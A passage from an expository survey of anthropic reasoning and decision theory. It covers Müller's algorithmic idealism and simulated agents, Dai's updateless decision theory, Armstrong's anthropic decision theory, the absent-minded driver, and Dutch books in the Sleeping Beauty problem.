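The theory also bears on the dispute about survival. Müller imagines a meteorite that has a 99 per cent chance of killing Bob. Alice will probably see him die, but Bob must have a next state, so the branches in which he dies don't affect what he should expect. Suppose programs that contain Alice's world make up all but a billionth of Bob's weight before the impact. The 1 per cent of their weight in which he survives still exceeds the weight of all other programs by ten million to one, so he should expect the meteorite to miss. If his chance of survival were one in a trillion, the other programs would outweigh Alice's world by about a thousand to one, and his next experience would probably have nothing to do with her world.

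In this version Bob survives with his memory intact, but Müller suspects this results only from the rule against forgetting. He speculates that the impact would erase much of Bob's memory and that Bob would start almost afresh. He therefore doubts his theory supports "quantum suicide", in which someone uses a lethal device in the hope of experiencing only the branches where she wins.

### Simulated agents

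Müller applies the same reasoning to a computer simulation of Alice in which she is about to suffer. He thinks the ethical question is whether running the program raises her own chance of suffering. His answer depends on whether information from outside reaches the simulation.

A closed simulation receives only random bits after it starts. While the simulated Alice is still simple, she is a probabilistic zombie, meaning that what happens to her on the computer needn't match the probabilities of what she will experience next. Later the two will agree, but he argues that the computer doesn't cause this, because the simulated world is a short program that contributes to the universal distribution whether or not anyone runs it. He compares running it to watching a documentary about a war, which doesn't harm the soldiers. By the same argument, switching off the simulation doesn't kill anyone.

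In an open simulation, the programmers intervene or talk to Alice, so the shortest program for her experience must include part of their world. Their choices therefore affect what she is likely to experience next, and torturing her is as wrong as it would be outside the computer.

The argument for closed simulations is least convincing when the program starts from a scan of a real brain. The shortest program for the scan may well be one that simulates our world and points to the computer. Most of the simulated person's weight would then come from our world, even if nobody ever talks to her, so whether we run the simulation would affect her chances. A brain scan may count as information from outside, but then the simulations people care most about would hardly ever be closed.

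### Algorithmic idealism

Müller's *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) presents these ideas as a general framework with two postulates. The first is that everything there is to infer about an agent at a given moment depends on its "self state", an abstract pattern, and not on its location in a world. The second is that each possible next state has an objective chance, which is the probability a universal method of induction would assign it given a complete description of the present state. The earlier theory, now called the bit model, is one way to make this framework precise.

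He introduces the framework with a story about a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and simulate him. The patient asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor replies that there is nothing to be uncertain about, since the patient already knows everything that will happen in the world. Asking the simulated person afterwards won't help, because he will say he woke up whether he is the patient or a new person with the patient's memories.

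*Algorithmic Idealism* rejects the doctor's view. Müller considers it absurd that nothing could be said beforehand about what to expect, since anyone can agree to the procedure and find out what happens to them. But the doctor can accept that someone will wake up in the simulation and still deny any further fact about whether that person is the patient. This position isn't obviously absurd, and it is close to the strict one Dai described.

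The framework still has no model that allows forgetting, which *Algorithmic Idealism* calls the erasure problem. Müller's earlier paper contains a speculative argument that forgetting could also explain some features of quantum theory. In a Bell experiment, two distant laboratories compare their results. In a classical world without faster-than-light influences, a certain combination of correlations can't exceed 2, whereas quantum theory allows about 2.83. Müller imagines that Alice sometimes returns to the exact state she was in before a run, and so forgets that run. In his example she forgets half of the runs, and the ones she remembers give a value of 4. Forgetting can therefore make a classical computation look non-classical, but a value of 4 is more than quantum theory permits.

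### Wigner's friend without quantum theory

*On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (Jones and Müller 2024, revised June 2026) connects the copying problem with a puzzle in physics. In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory. The friend sees a definite result, but Wigner, outside, has to describe the friend and the particle as a combination of both possible results.

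In a recent version by Bong and colleagues, Charlie measures one of two entangled particles in a sealed laboratory. Alice then either asks him what he saw or reverses his measurement, including his memory of it, and measures the particle herself. Bob measures the other particle far away. Quantum theory allows correlations between Alice's and Bob's results that contradict three assumptions taken together: that an observed event is a single fact for everyone, that Alice's and Bob's choices of measurement are independent of earlier events, and that a choice in one place doesn't affect distant results. Anyone who keeps the last two assumptions has to give up a single probability distribution over everyone's observations.

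Jones and Müller use "Restriction A" to mean a theory's failure to give joint probabilities for what all agents will observe. They argue that copying people produces it without any quantum physics. They imagine creatures that reproduce by splitting into two, each with the original's memories. When such a creature talks about "my" future observations, it is unclear whose observations it means. Jones and Müller compare treating Restriction A as distinctively quantum to popular accounts of entanglement that describe only ordinary correlation, like that between a pair of shoes in two boxes.

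Dai's case fits this description, since physics predicts three people at time 2 but doesn't give your chance of being each one. But the correlations in Charlie's case rule out a joint distribution unless one of the other assumptions is false, whereas in a simple copying case you can add either the rule "one half" or "one third" to physics without contradiction. Jones and Müller also construct more elaborate cases, in which copied agents reason about one another, to make the comparison closer.

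In *Algorithmic Idealism*, Müller regards it as a defect if a theory doesn't let a single agent work out what to expect, and he intends the postulate about the next state to fix this. He accepts the same restriction for several agents because he thinks a shared world is only an approximation.

### Does the theory answer Dai's question?

Like the weights in UDASSA, the probabilities in Müller's theory depend on the choice of universal machine. Müller replies that you may choose any machine as long as you keep using the same one, and that his theory's only predictions are those that hold for every choice of machine. He compares this with the move from Newton's physics to quantum theory. Physicists learned to accept probabilities in place of definite outcomes, and he thinks they might also learn to accept a set of probability distributions in place of a single one.

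This is consistent, but the machines' predictions match mainly for the long run. The patient faces a single scan and Dai's traveller faces two copyings, so the bit model doesn't determine whether the original's chance in either case is 1/2, 1/3 or something else.

Repeated copying raises another difficulty. Suppose a machine copies you 30 times, and each time you learn whether you are the original before it copies you again. If you have an even chance of being the original each time, the probability of being the original every time is about one in a billion. But "always follow the original" is also a simple rule. If its program is ten bits longer than the program for an even chance, it starts with about a thousandth of the weight. After being the original 30 times, you should then favour this rule over an even chance by about a million to one, and expect to be the original again. But the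 copy made next will remember the same 30 results and will have had the same expectation.

Müller has a stronger reply to the worry about how to encode a state. He proves that the set of universal distributions stays the same under any computable relabelling that has a computable inverse and preserves the order in which bits arrive. Swapping every 0 with every 1, for example, changes individual distributions but not the set. The theorem doesn't cover two encodings that differ in how many bits a moment adds or in which bits came first. Brains also overwrite old information, so a brain scan isn't the ever-growing record that the theorem describes.

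Critics may also object that a theory with no physical world at its foundation can't be tested where it matters, since nobody else can check what the patient experiences. *Algorithmic Idealism* answers that the theory also makes predictions everyone can check, and that their success should increase our trust in its private ones. But universal induction matches successful science because it learns from the same data. Someone who accepts ordinary physics and adds a rule for counting copies makes the same predictions in the laboratory, so those successes can't show which view is right about the patient. Müller can reply that his theory explains why there are simple laws at all, while his rival assumes them. How much this counts in his favour depends on whether the gap in his main theorem can be closed, and whether there is a version of the theory in which people can forget.

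## What becomes of the weights in a decision theory that never updates?

In 2007, Dai used a game in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* to explain why he had given up the absolute self-selection assumption. Suppose a mad scientist has scanned your brain, destroying it, and now runs you as a computer simulation. You cannot escape, but he will support your spouse and children if you win the game. He throws a fair ten-sided die numbered 0 to 9, and you guess whether it landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 duplicates of you before you answer. The simulations are identical and deterministic, so they all give the same answer.

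Dai treats the ten results as ten universes. One contains 91 copies of you, and the other nine contain one copy each. If all 100 copies have equal weight, your credence that the die landed on 0 should be

91 / (91 + 9) = 0.91.

Dai would guess "not 0", even though the reasoning so far seems to favor "0". The scientist supports one family per universe, however many copies of you answer correctly, so "not 0" wins the money for your family in nine universes out of ten and "0" in only one.

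If he paid every copy that guessed right, "0" would earn 91 prizes across the ten universes and "not 0" would earn nine. Dai suspects that the absolute assumption appeals to people because nobody has been able to copy a mind. Without copying, the weight of your moments stays proportional to the weight of the outcomes you affect, so you would make the same bets using either weight.

One commenter defended the figure of 0.91. Perhaps you should expect to see a 0 if the scientist shows you the die, even though "not 0" is the better guess for your family. Dai's game doesn't rule this out, but it does show that you can't always choose a guess by asking which one is probably right.

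Another commenter doubted that the universal distribution gives 0.91, because a program needs extra bits to specify which copy you are. Picking out one of 91 copies takes about 6.5 bits, which divides each copy's weight by 91, so the credence in 0 falls back to 0.1. *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* also assumes that copying someone adds a bit to each copy's description. This is right for tracking locators, but the credence returns to 0.91 if the locators are fixed addresses of equal length. You can make the better guess without deciding which kind of locator to use.

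### One choice for every copy

Dai (2001) had proposed a way to do without such credences six years earlier, in *no need for anthropic reasoning*. Dai imagines an oracle, an unconscious machine that answers questions in whatever way best promotes some goal, such as social welfare. Most proposals for the reference class leave out unconscious things, so the oracle can't treat itself as a random observer. Instead it finds every instance of itself considering the same question. For each possible answer, it works out what would happen if all of them gave that answer, and it then gives the one with the best results. Dai suggests that people can decide in the same way. Someone betting on a coin can consider what would happen if all her indistinguishable copies took the bet, without asking how likely the coin is to have landed heads.

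Mallah objected that the oracle still needs a measure. Social welfare depends on how many conscious thoughts there are and how happy they are, so the oracle can't pursue it without some way of identifying and measuring thoughts. Dai replied that a goal can concern any property of the whole structure of computation, so it could ignore consciousness or count simulated thoughts differently from real ones. He saw no objective grounds for calling such goals unreasonable. Mallah's point still applies to anyone who cares about experiences, because she needs to know how much each copy's experience counts even though she may not need to know how likely she is to be each copy.

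Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) developed the method into updateless decision theory (UDT). He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm can read its own source code and receives an input X, a string of bits that contains all its memories and sensory data. It must return an output string Y.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal statement. It starts with a list of programs, which we can think of as worlds. A policy f assigns an output to every input the agent might receive. E is a list of histories, one for each program, that describes everything that happens when the programs run. M(f, E) is the probability that these would be the histories if the agent followed f, and U(E) is how good they would be. The expected utility of a policy is

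EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over every possible E.

The agent finds the policy f* with the highest expected utility. Only then does it look at its input X, and it returns f*(X).

The sum contains no probability of being a particular copy. M depends on a policy and a list of histories, and U depends on the histories alone, so uncertainty about the agent's location can't enter the calculation. The histories record how many copies exist, but that number affects the result only if U depends on it.

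In the die game, every copy has the same input, so there are two policies to compare. Take ten programs, one for each face of the die. Given a policy, we know exactly what happens in each program, so M gives one list of histories probability 1. Let U be the fraction of the ten families that get the money. Then

EU("0") = 1/10 and EU("not 0") = 9/10.

Each world still has a weight of 1/10, which is part of U here. If worlds have different weights, U has to include those too. Someone who moves from UDASSA to UDT can keep the factor 2^(−w) for each world, but the formula doesn't require the locator's factor, 2^(−ℓ).

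The formula is the second version of the theory, which Dai calls UDT1.1. The original version chose the best output only for the input it had received. Dai found a problem with this in a case where Omega, an imaginary being with great powers of prediction, copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy chooses option A or option B, and each gets $10 if their choices differ. If you are number 1, A is the right choice only if number 2 chooses B, but number 2 is following the same reasoning. Choosing a whole policy solves this, because "A if my number is 1, B if it is 2" earns $20 in total.

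Dai also describes cases in which the outcome depends on how you arrive at an output. Even a whole policy doesn't record this, because it only maps inputs to outputs. In one case, Omega shows you a million boxes and has put $1 million in every box except the one it predicted you would choose, so being hard to predict helps you. Dai later sketched a version called UDT2 that also chooses how long to think and which program to turn itself into, but he isn't very happy with it. McAllister notes that Dai doesn't specify how M works either, so an agent may still find it hard to tell what a policy would lead to.

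### Worlds the agent knows it isn't in

The theory is updateless because the agent never removes a world from the sum, even after learning that it isn't in that world. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. The policy of paying is worth

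1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950,

so someone who follows UDT pays even after seeing tails, when she can no longer gain anything in the world she is in.

This came up in the comments on a post by Dai (2009), *torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher*. One reader didn't care what happened in any world except the real one, and concluded that he might as well have updated on his evidence. The reply was that anyone who expects an offer like Omega's would want their future self to care about the other result, because that makes them better off now. That is a good reason to adopt the policy before the toss, but it is less likely to persuade someone who has already seen tails without having made such a plan, and the formula doesn't require her to care about the heads world. If U doesn't depend on what happens in worlds that conflict with her evidence, she will choose as if she had updated.

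### What Beauty should pay

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) takes the same approach to Sleeping Beauty, without saying how confident she should be in heads. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and Armstrong asks how much she should be willing to pay for it.

Suppose she will give all her winnings to a cause. On Sunday she knows that her later selves can't tell their wakings apart, so they will either buy every coupon they are offered or refuse every one. If they buy at a price of £x, she loses x once on heads and gains 1 − x twice on tails. The expected gain to the cause is

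1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive when x is below 2/3. Armstrong argues that her later selves should follow this plan. They have the same preferences as she does on Sunday, and someone whose preferences don't change shouldn't be willing to pay to alter her own future choices. The argument needs someone to make the plan, and in the Incubator nobody exists before the coin lands. Armstrong therefore adds the principle that such irrelevant details shouldn't affect the decision, so the people in the rooms should choose as if they were copies of an earlier person.

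The price is also 2/3 if Beauty wants each waking self to enjoy her own winnings and adds up their enjoyment. If she averages it, the two gains on tails count as one, so the expected value is

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x,

and she should pay up to 1/2. Armstrong describes a Beauty who might have this preference. She takes her winnings as chocolate, which she eats immediately, and all she values is remembering the pleasure a week later. On tails the drug leaves her with only one such memory.

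These are the bets we would expect from people with credences of 2/3 and 1/2 in tails, respectively. Armstrong traces the two answers to different ways of counting correct guesses. If a million Incubators run and every person created guesses tails, two-thirds of the people are right. But if we count one result per Incubator, guessing tails is right no more often than guessing heads.

The average may also include people outside the experiment. Suppose Beauty cares about Ω other people who exist however the coin lands. Buying at £x changes the average by −x / (1 + Ω) on heads and by 2(1 − x) / (2 + Ω) on tails. These balance when

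x = (2Ω + 2) / (3Ω + 4).

The price is 1/2 with no outsiders and 3/5 with two, and it approaches 2/3 as Ω grows. Armstrong calls this closely analogous to the problem of choosing a reference class under SSA. In this case the formulas are identical, since adding k other moments to Beauty's class under SSSA gave tails a credence of (2k + 2) / (3k + 4). It seems less strange for an average to depend on whom she cares about than for a belief about a coin to depend on whom she counts as similar to herself.

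### Selfish copies

A selfish Beauty is harder to deal with, because her copies don't share a goal. In the Incubator case, Armstrong calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Both exist if the coin lands tails, but only one exists if it lands heads, and each is equally likely to be that one. He then distinguishes two ways for Sleeping Beauty to be selfish.

If she is physically selfish, she cares only about that particular person, so she doesn't mind what happens on heads if only Snow White exists. Her expected gain is

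1/4 × (−x) + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − 3x/4,

and she pays up to 2/3. If she is psychologically selfish, she cares about whichever of the two exists on heads, since they have the same mind, but only about herself on tails. Her expected gain is then

1/4 × (−x) + 1/4 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x,

and she pays up to 1/2.

| What she cares about | Highest price |
|---|---|
| A cause outside herself | 2/3 |
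| Total gains of all copies | 2/3 |
| Average gains of all copies | 1/2 |
| One physical person | 2/3 |
| Whoever has her mind on heads, herself on tails | 1/2 |

Armstrong can't appeal to a common plan in his argument about selfish copies, so he relies on a further principle, that agents should choose alike in two situations with the same possible linked decisions and the same payoffs for each agent. He acknowledges that a causal decision theorist, who evaluates an act only by what it causes, could reject this principle. He also thinks selfishness is an unstable concept, because agents who can change their definition of it will have a reason to do so.

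### Decisions that go together

Identical copies in identical rooms will decide alike, but Armstrong wants anthropic decision theory (ADT) to cover people who differ. He defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach, and calls it self-confirming if it comes true whenever both believe it. For two identical agents, "We will both decide the same way" is self-confirming, but "We will decide in opposite ways" isn't, because they will still reach the same decision if they both believe it.

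An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same. It then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds. For Beauty, heads and tails each have probability 1/2, whatever she cares about.

In one of Armstrong's examples, each copy has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding the coupon pretty enough to be worth an extra 5p. Both agents buy if the price is below £2/3 and both refuse if it is more than 5p above that, so in these cases they can still rely on deciding alike. In between, neither buys, though they can't assume this in advance without making it false. Armstrong would like to extend the cooperation to this range. Agents who differ may also disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating. He leaves this negotiation problem aside and says that ADT is incomplete without a solution.

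### Responsibility and probability

If Beauty's credence in tails is 2/3 and a halfer's is 1/2, one might hope to find out which of them is right by watching them bet. Armstrong argues that this doesn't work, because a bet also depends on how much responsibility a person takes for what her copies do. Suppose Beauty uses SIA and counts only the coupon in front of her. The expected gain is

2/3 × (1 − x) − 1/3 × x = 2/3 − x.

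Now suppose she uses SSA, which gives tails 1/2, but takes responsibility for the purchases at both wakings. She gets

1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2.

Both calculations give a highest price of 2/3. SIA counts the second waking in the probability, while SSA with total responsibility counts it in the payoff.

The same holds in the die game, where the copies share one prize. With SIA, the credence in 0 is 0.91, but each of the 91 copies contributes 1/91 of the winning guess, so "0" scores 0.91/91 = 0.01 and "not 0" scores 0.09. With SSA and total responsibility, the scores are 0.1 and 0.9, so "not 0" is nine times as good either way.

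The agreement depends on the reference class. If k(w) people in a world decide alike, dividing responsibility among them turns SIA's weight for that world, P(w) × n(w), into P(w) × n(w) / k(w). SSA divides by the size of the reference class instead, so a match is guaranteed only if the class contains exactly the people who share the decision. Armstrong ensures this by including only Beauty's own wakings in the experiment. If she adds the two wakings of Neal's Prince to the class, SSSA gives tails 3/5, and total responsibility raises her price to 3/4, even though the Prince isn't buying anything.

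### From probabilities to ethics

ADT can explain the Presumptuous Philosopher's bets without giving her strange beliefs about physics. In Armstrong's version, the small universe contains one such philosopher, the large one contains a trillion trillion, and the two universes are equally likely on physical grounds. If she wants to maximise everyone's total benefit, she should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one that the universe is large, because all her copies will make the same bet and a small win in the large universe will happen a trillion trillion times. Armstrong says that if she is selfish, she should bet at even odds. This holds if she is psychologically selfish, but by his own calculation for Beauty, a physically selfish philosopher would still bet like a believer in SIA, because she ignores small universes in which she doesn't exist.

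He treats the Doomsday argument in a similar way. Let X be an event that ensures humanity's long-term survival, and let Y be an unrelated event with the same probability p. A coupon on either event pays £1. There will be Ω humans in all if X happens and a smaller number ω if it doesn't. For someone who wants to raise humanity's average welfare, the coupons are worth

X: p/Ω

Y: p × [p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω].

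With p = 1/2 and Neal's figures of 10¹⁴ and 10¹¹ humans, the coupon on Y is worth about 500 times as much. The Doomsday argument gives the same ratio, since it lowers the credence in X to about 1/1,000 and leaves Y at 1/2. The person who averages welfare still gives X a probability of 1/2, but she prefers the coupon on Y because £1 changes the average more when there are fewer people. Armstrong calls this a quirk of her preferences. Someone who adds up welfare would value the coupons equally.

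In *torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher*, Dai had already described this effect in general terms, writing that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". He turns the philosopher's claim into a choice about whether to run the physicists' experiment, which costs $1. If everyone skips it and assumes the universe is large, a power plant will be built on that assumption, and in a small universe it will blow up and kill someone. The large universe contains a trillion times as many people making the decision, so skipping the experiment saves a trillion people a dollar each for every person it kills. Dai compares this to Eliezer Yudkowsky's question of whether it could be right to torture one person to spare a vast number of others a speck of dust in the eye.

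A reader complained that the death complicates the example unnecessarily and suggested using only dust specks. Everyone would choose between taking one speck each if the universe is large and a hundred each if it is small. Adding up specks clearly favours the second option, and this is much easier to accept. Some of the resistance to the philosopher's bets may therefore come from reluctance to trade lives for small sums rather than from any view about where she is. But her original claim was about which theory is true, and physicists might still want to know that even when nothing depends on it.

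### Putting a measure back

Adding and averaging are two ways of valuing Beauty's wakings, but she could also give each waking its own weight. Let the heads waking have weight h and the two tails wakings have weights a and b. If she buys at every waking for £x, the expected value is

1/2 × h × (−x) + 1/2 × (a + b) × (1 − x).

This is positive if x is less than

(a + b) / (h + a + b).

| h | a | b | Highest price |
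|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 5/9 |

She pays what she would if she added up her gains when all three wakings have equal weight, and what she would if she averaged them when the two tails wakings together weigh as much as the heads waking (a + b = h). The last row uses the code for numbered rooms, with Monday as Room 1 and Tuesday as Room 2.

The universal measure can therefore be part of U even though it no longer supplies the probabilities. The highest price Beauty will pay equals the credence in tails that the same weights would give, so we can't tell from her purchases whether she treats the weights as beliefs about where she is or as degrees of concern. In 2007 Dai treated them as degrees of concern. He argued that if observer-moments aren't sampled, there is no need for one objective measure to sample from, and people can choose their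 own.

He later argued for discounting individuals by a measure based on complexity, though he wrote in his post on the philosopher that he was undecided between this and treating the choice of prior as more or less arbitrary. The discount greatly affects whether the experiment that costs $1 is worthwhile. Suppose the small universe has one decision-maker, in Room 1, and the large one has a trillion, in numbered rooms. With equal weights, running the experiment is worthwhile only if a death is worse than losing about a trillion dollars. With the weights from the code, the trillion people together count only twice as much as the person in Room 1. If the potential victim has the same weight as that person, the experiment is worthwhile as long as a death is worse than losing $3.

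The formula for UDT doesn't favour these weights over any others. *an attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* considers it fairly normal to add up the happiness of all moments, weighted by how simple their locations and universes are. It calls it wacky to weight moments by how their happiness ranks, so that some count for more just because they are happier. Either approach can serve as U. Someone who treats the weights as her own preferences can also choose weights simple enough for her to calculate.

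She may need some weights if there are infinitely many people. Armstrong says that ADT works as usual with infinitely many observers if utilities are bounded or there are finitely many options. Bounded utilities do help, but having few options doesn't. Return to the infinite row of rooms in which God fills the odd-numbered rooms on heads and the even-numbered rooms on tails. Everyone can buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails. There are only two options, buying and refusing, but someone who adds up gains equally finds that buying brings an infinite loss on heads and an infinite gain on tails. She can't compare the two. Someone who averages can, because everyone in a given world gains or loses the same amount, and she pays up to 50p. With the weights from the code, the highest price is

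(1/4) / (3/4 + 1/4) = 1/4.

She would pay at most 25p for a coupon that pays £1 on the toss of a fair coin, because she gives people in odd-numbered rooms three times as much weight as people in even-numbered rooms.

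## Can an agent that updates reach the same choices?

Armstrong's Beauty can update when she wakes and still arrive at her price of 2/3, as long as she pairs her rule for self-locating credence with the right view of which consequences to attribute to her choice. The two main views are causal and evidential decision theory.

### Causes and evidence

Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by its effects, holding fixed everything the act can't influence, including what your copies do in other rooms. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to leave the transparent one. Your choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so a causal decision theorist takes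 both and gets $1,000 more than she would have gotten from the opaque box alone.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what you should expect to happen, given that you perform it. In Newcomb's problem, taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that the million is inside, so an evidential decision theorist leaves the $1,000. An agent who chose a policy before the prediction, as in UDT, would also take only the opaque box. The evidential decision theorist also counts what her copies do, because her own choice is evidence about theirs. This amounts to Armstrong's total responsibility, while a causal reasoner counts only the coupon in front of her.

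### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to take the second exit from the highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he takes neither, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. He knows he is absent-minded. When he reaches an exit, he won't be able to tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

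He therefore has to follow the same policy at both. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff is

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

Never exiting is worth 1 and tossing a fair coin is worth 1.25. The best value of p is 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

Suppose the driver can't randomise, so his best plan is never to exit. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting is then worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, which is better than the 1 he gets from his plan, so he now prefers to exit. Yet he always knew he would reach an intersection, and he still wants the same things. Battigalli (1997) contrasts this with the usual examples of inconsistent planning, in which people's preferences change. The driver's reasoning also undermines itself. If he would exit here, he would have exited at the first intersection, so this must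 be the first, and he should continue.

Randomising doesn't remove the conflict if he thinks of himself as choosing a new policy for the rest of the trip. Let α be his credence that he is at the first intersection. The new policy is worth

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p),

and the best p is (7α − 3)/(6α), or 0 if that is negative. Someone who had planned to continue with probability 2/3 might reasonably set α at 3/5, for reasons explained below. He would then want to lower p to 1/3. The only plan he wouldn't want to change is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19.

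A causal reasoner thinks about the intersection differently. He asks what would happen if he continued or exited just this once and followed his plan at the other intersection. If his plan is p = 2/3, he visits the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. The expected number of visits is 5/3, so weighting the intersections by expected visits, as SIA would, gives

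α = 1 / (5/3) = 3/5.

An SSA-like rule divides the probability among trips, then splits each trip's share equally among its visits. A third of trips have one visit and the rest have two, so α = 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3.

| | Continue | Exit |
|---|---|---|
| At the first intersection | 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 | 0 |
| At the second intersection | 1 | 4 |
| Expected value if α = 3/5 | 8/5 | 8/5 |
| Expected value if α = 2/3 | 5/3 | 4/3 |

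With α = 3/5, continuing and exiting are equally good, and so is any mixture of the two. He therefore has no reason to depart from his plan, which makes it what decision theorists call ratifiable, or stable. With α = 2/3, he would rather continue for certain, so the best policy isn't stable. The policy that is stable under the SSA-like rule continues with probability about 0.74 and is worth about 1.32 instead of 1.33. The loss is small here, but the causal driver needs α = 3/5 to follow the best plan.

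### Why expected visits are the right weights

Suppose the driver raises p very slightly at both intersections. At the first, which he always visits, continuing is worth 4 − 3p more than exiting. At the second, which he visits with probability p, it is worth 3 less. To a first approximation, the effect on his expected payoff is proportional to

1 × (4 − 3p) + p × (−3) = 4 − 6p.

This is the slope of 4p − 3p². (For a small enough change in p, the chance that his action changes at both intersections on the same trip is negligible.) Dividing the same sum by the expected number of visits gives the gain that a causal reasoner with SIA-like credences expects from continuing. At the best policy the slope is zero, so he is indifferent between continuing and exiting.

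Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a single decision-maker who forgets has no reason to depart from any policy that was best in advance, provided he reasons causally and weights situations by how often he expects to visit them. Their proof assumes that he treats his behaviour on other visits as fixed, whatever he does now. They think that this assumption and its opposite, that he would do the same again, are each plausible in some cases, but that neither is always valid.

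*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) considers a driver who planned to exit at every intersection and so knows he is at the first. If he reasons causally, he expects that if he continues now, he will exit at the next intersection and get home. If he instead took his current choice as evidence of his next one, he would expect to continue again and end up at the motel.

An evidential driver can also reach the best policy, but he needs different credences. He was certain to reach an intersection, so he can treat reaching one as no evidence about how the trip will go. If he also assumes that his present choice of p settles what he does at both intersections, his expected payoff is 4p − 3p², and he chooses p = 2/3. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies both pairings of decision theory and credence rule. It calls the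 evidential driver's rule generalised double halving and the causal driver's rule generalised thirding.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

One way to test a rule for self-locating credence is to turn the puzzle into a decision and see whether the rule leads to a choice that looks reasonable on reflection. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* examines this approach. The best-known tests of this kind are Dutch books, which are sets of bets that someone would accept one at a time but that together guarantee her a loss.

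Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, recounts a Dutch book that the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised against halfers, who give heads 1/2 in Sleeping Beauty. On Sunday a bookie sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 on tails. At each waking he sells her a bet that costs 10 and pays 20 on heads. If she gives heads 1/2 throughout, each bet looks fair, and slightly better odds would make her want to accept. On heads she loses 15 on Sunday's bet and gains 10 on the waking bet, a net loss of 5. On tails she gains 15 on Sunday's bet and loses 10 at each of two wakings, which is also a net loss of 5.

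The calculation assumes that she thinks about one waking at a time. An evidential halfer expects to accept at both wakings if she accepts now, so the waking bet is worth

1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5,

and she refuses it. Armstrong's coupon, which pays £1 on tails at each waking, shows how the four combinations compare.

| Credence in tails | Purchases she counts | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | This one (causal) | 1/2 |
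| 1/2 | All of them (evidential) | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | This one (causal) | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | All of them (evidential) | 4/5 |

If she adds up her winnings, the right limit as judged on Sunday is 2/3. The causal halfer ignores the second waking, and the evidential thirder counts it twice. A bookie can exploit the evidential thirder too. On Sunday he makes a bet with her in which she wins 60p on heads and loses 60p on tails, and at each waking he sells her a coupon for 75p. Overall, she loses 15p on heads and 10p on tails.

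Conitzer reports that the philosopher Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that the other two combinations, causal thirders and evidential halfers, are safe from Dutch books. Both count the second waking exactly once, like Armstrong's two calculations. Piccione and Rubinstein had noticed a related problem for the SSA-like rule. Someone using it would accept a bet that wins $1.10 at the single heads visit and loses $1 at each of the two tails visits. The bet isn't certain to lose money, but it loses 45 cents on average.

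A Dutch book shows little if the bookie knows something that Beauty doesn't. For example, he could sell a thirder a bet on Sunday that costs 15 and pays 30 on heads, and then, only on Monday, a bet that costs 20 and pays 30 on tails. She loses 5 either way, but the bookie has to know that it is Monday. If Beauty knows how he operates, she can infer from the second offer that it is Monday, and she lowers her credence in tails to 1/2. Hitchcock counts a bookie as fair if he could sleep and forget exactly as Beauty does and still offer the same bets, and Hitchcock's own Dutch book against halfers passes this test.

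Halfers have answered this in more than one way. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer's answer and argues that causal decision theory isn't suitable for the problem. A halfer who adopts evidential decision theory instead has to accept it in other problems too. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* denies that being open to a Dutch book shows that a halfer is irrational.

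### White rooms and black rooms

Conitzer found a Dutch book against evidential reasoners, whether halfers or thirders. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and forgets Monday's waking. One coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

| | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
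|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | white | white | black | black |
| Tuesday | grey | black | white | grey |
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. This rules out the last column, and in each of the other three, one of her two wakings is in a white room. Halfers and thirders should therefore agree that each of these columns has probability 1/3, which makes the probability that the second coin landed "opposite" 2/3.

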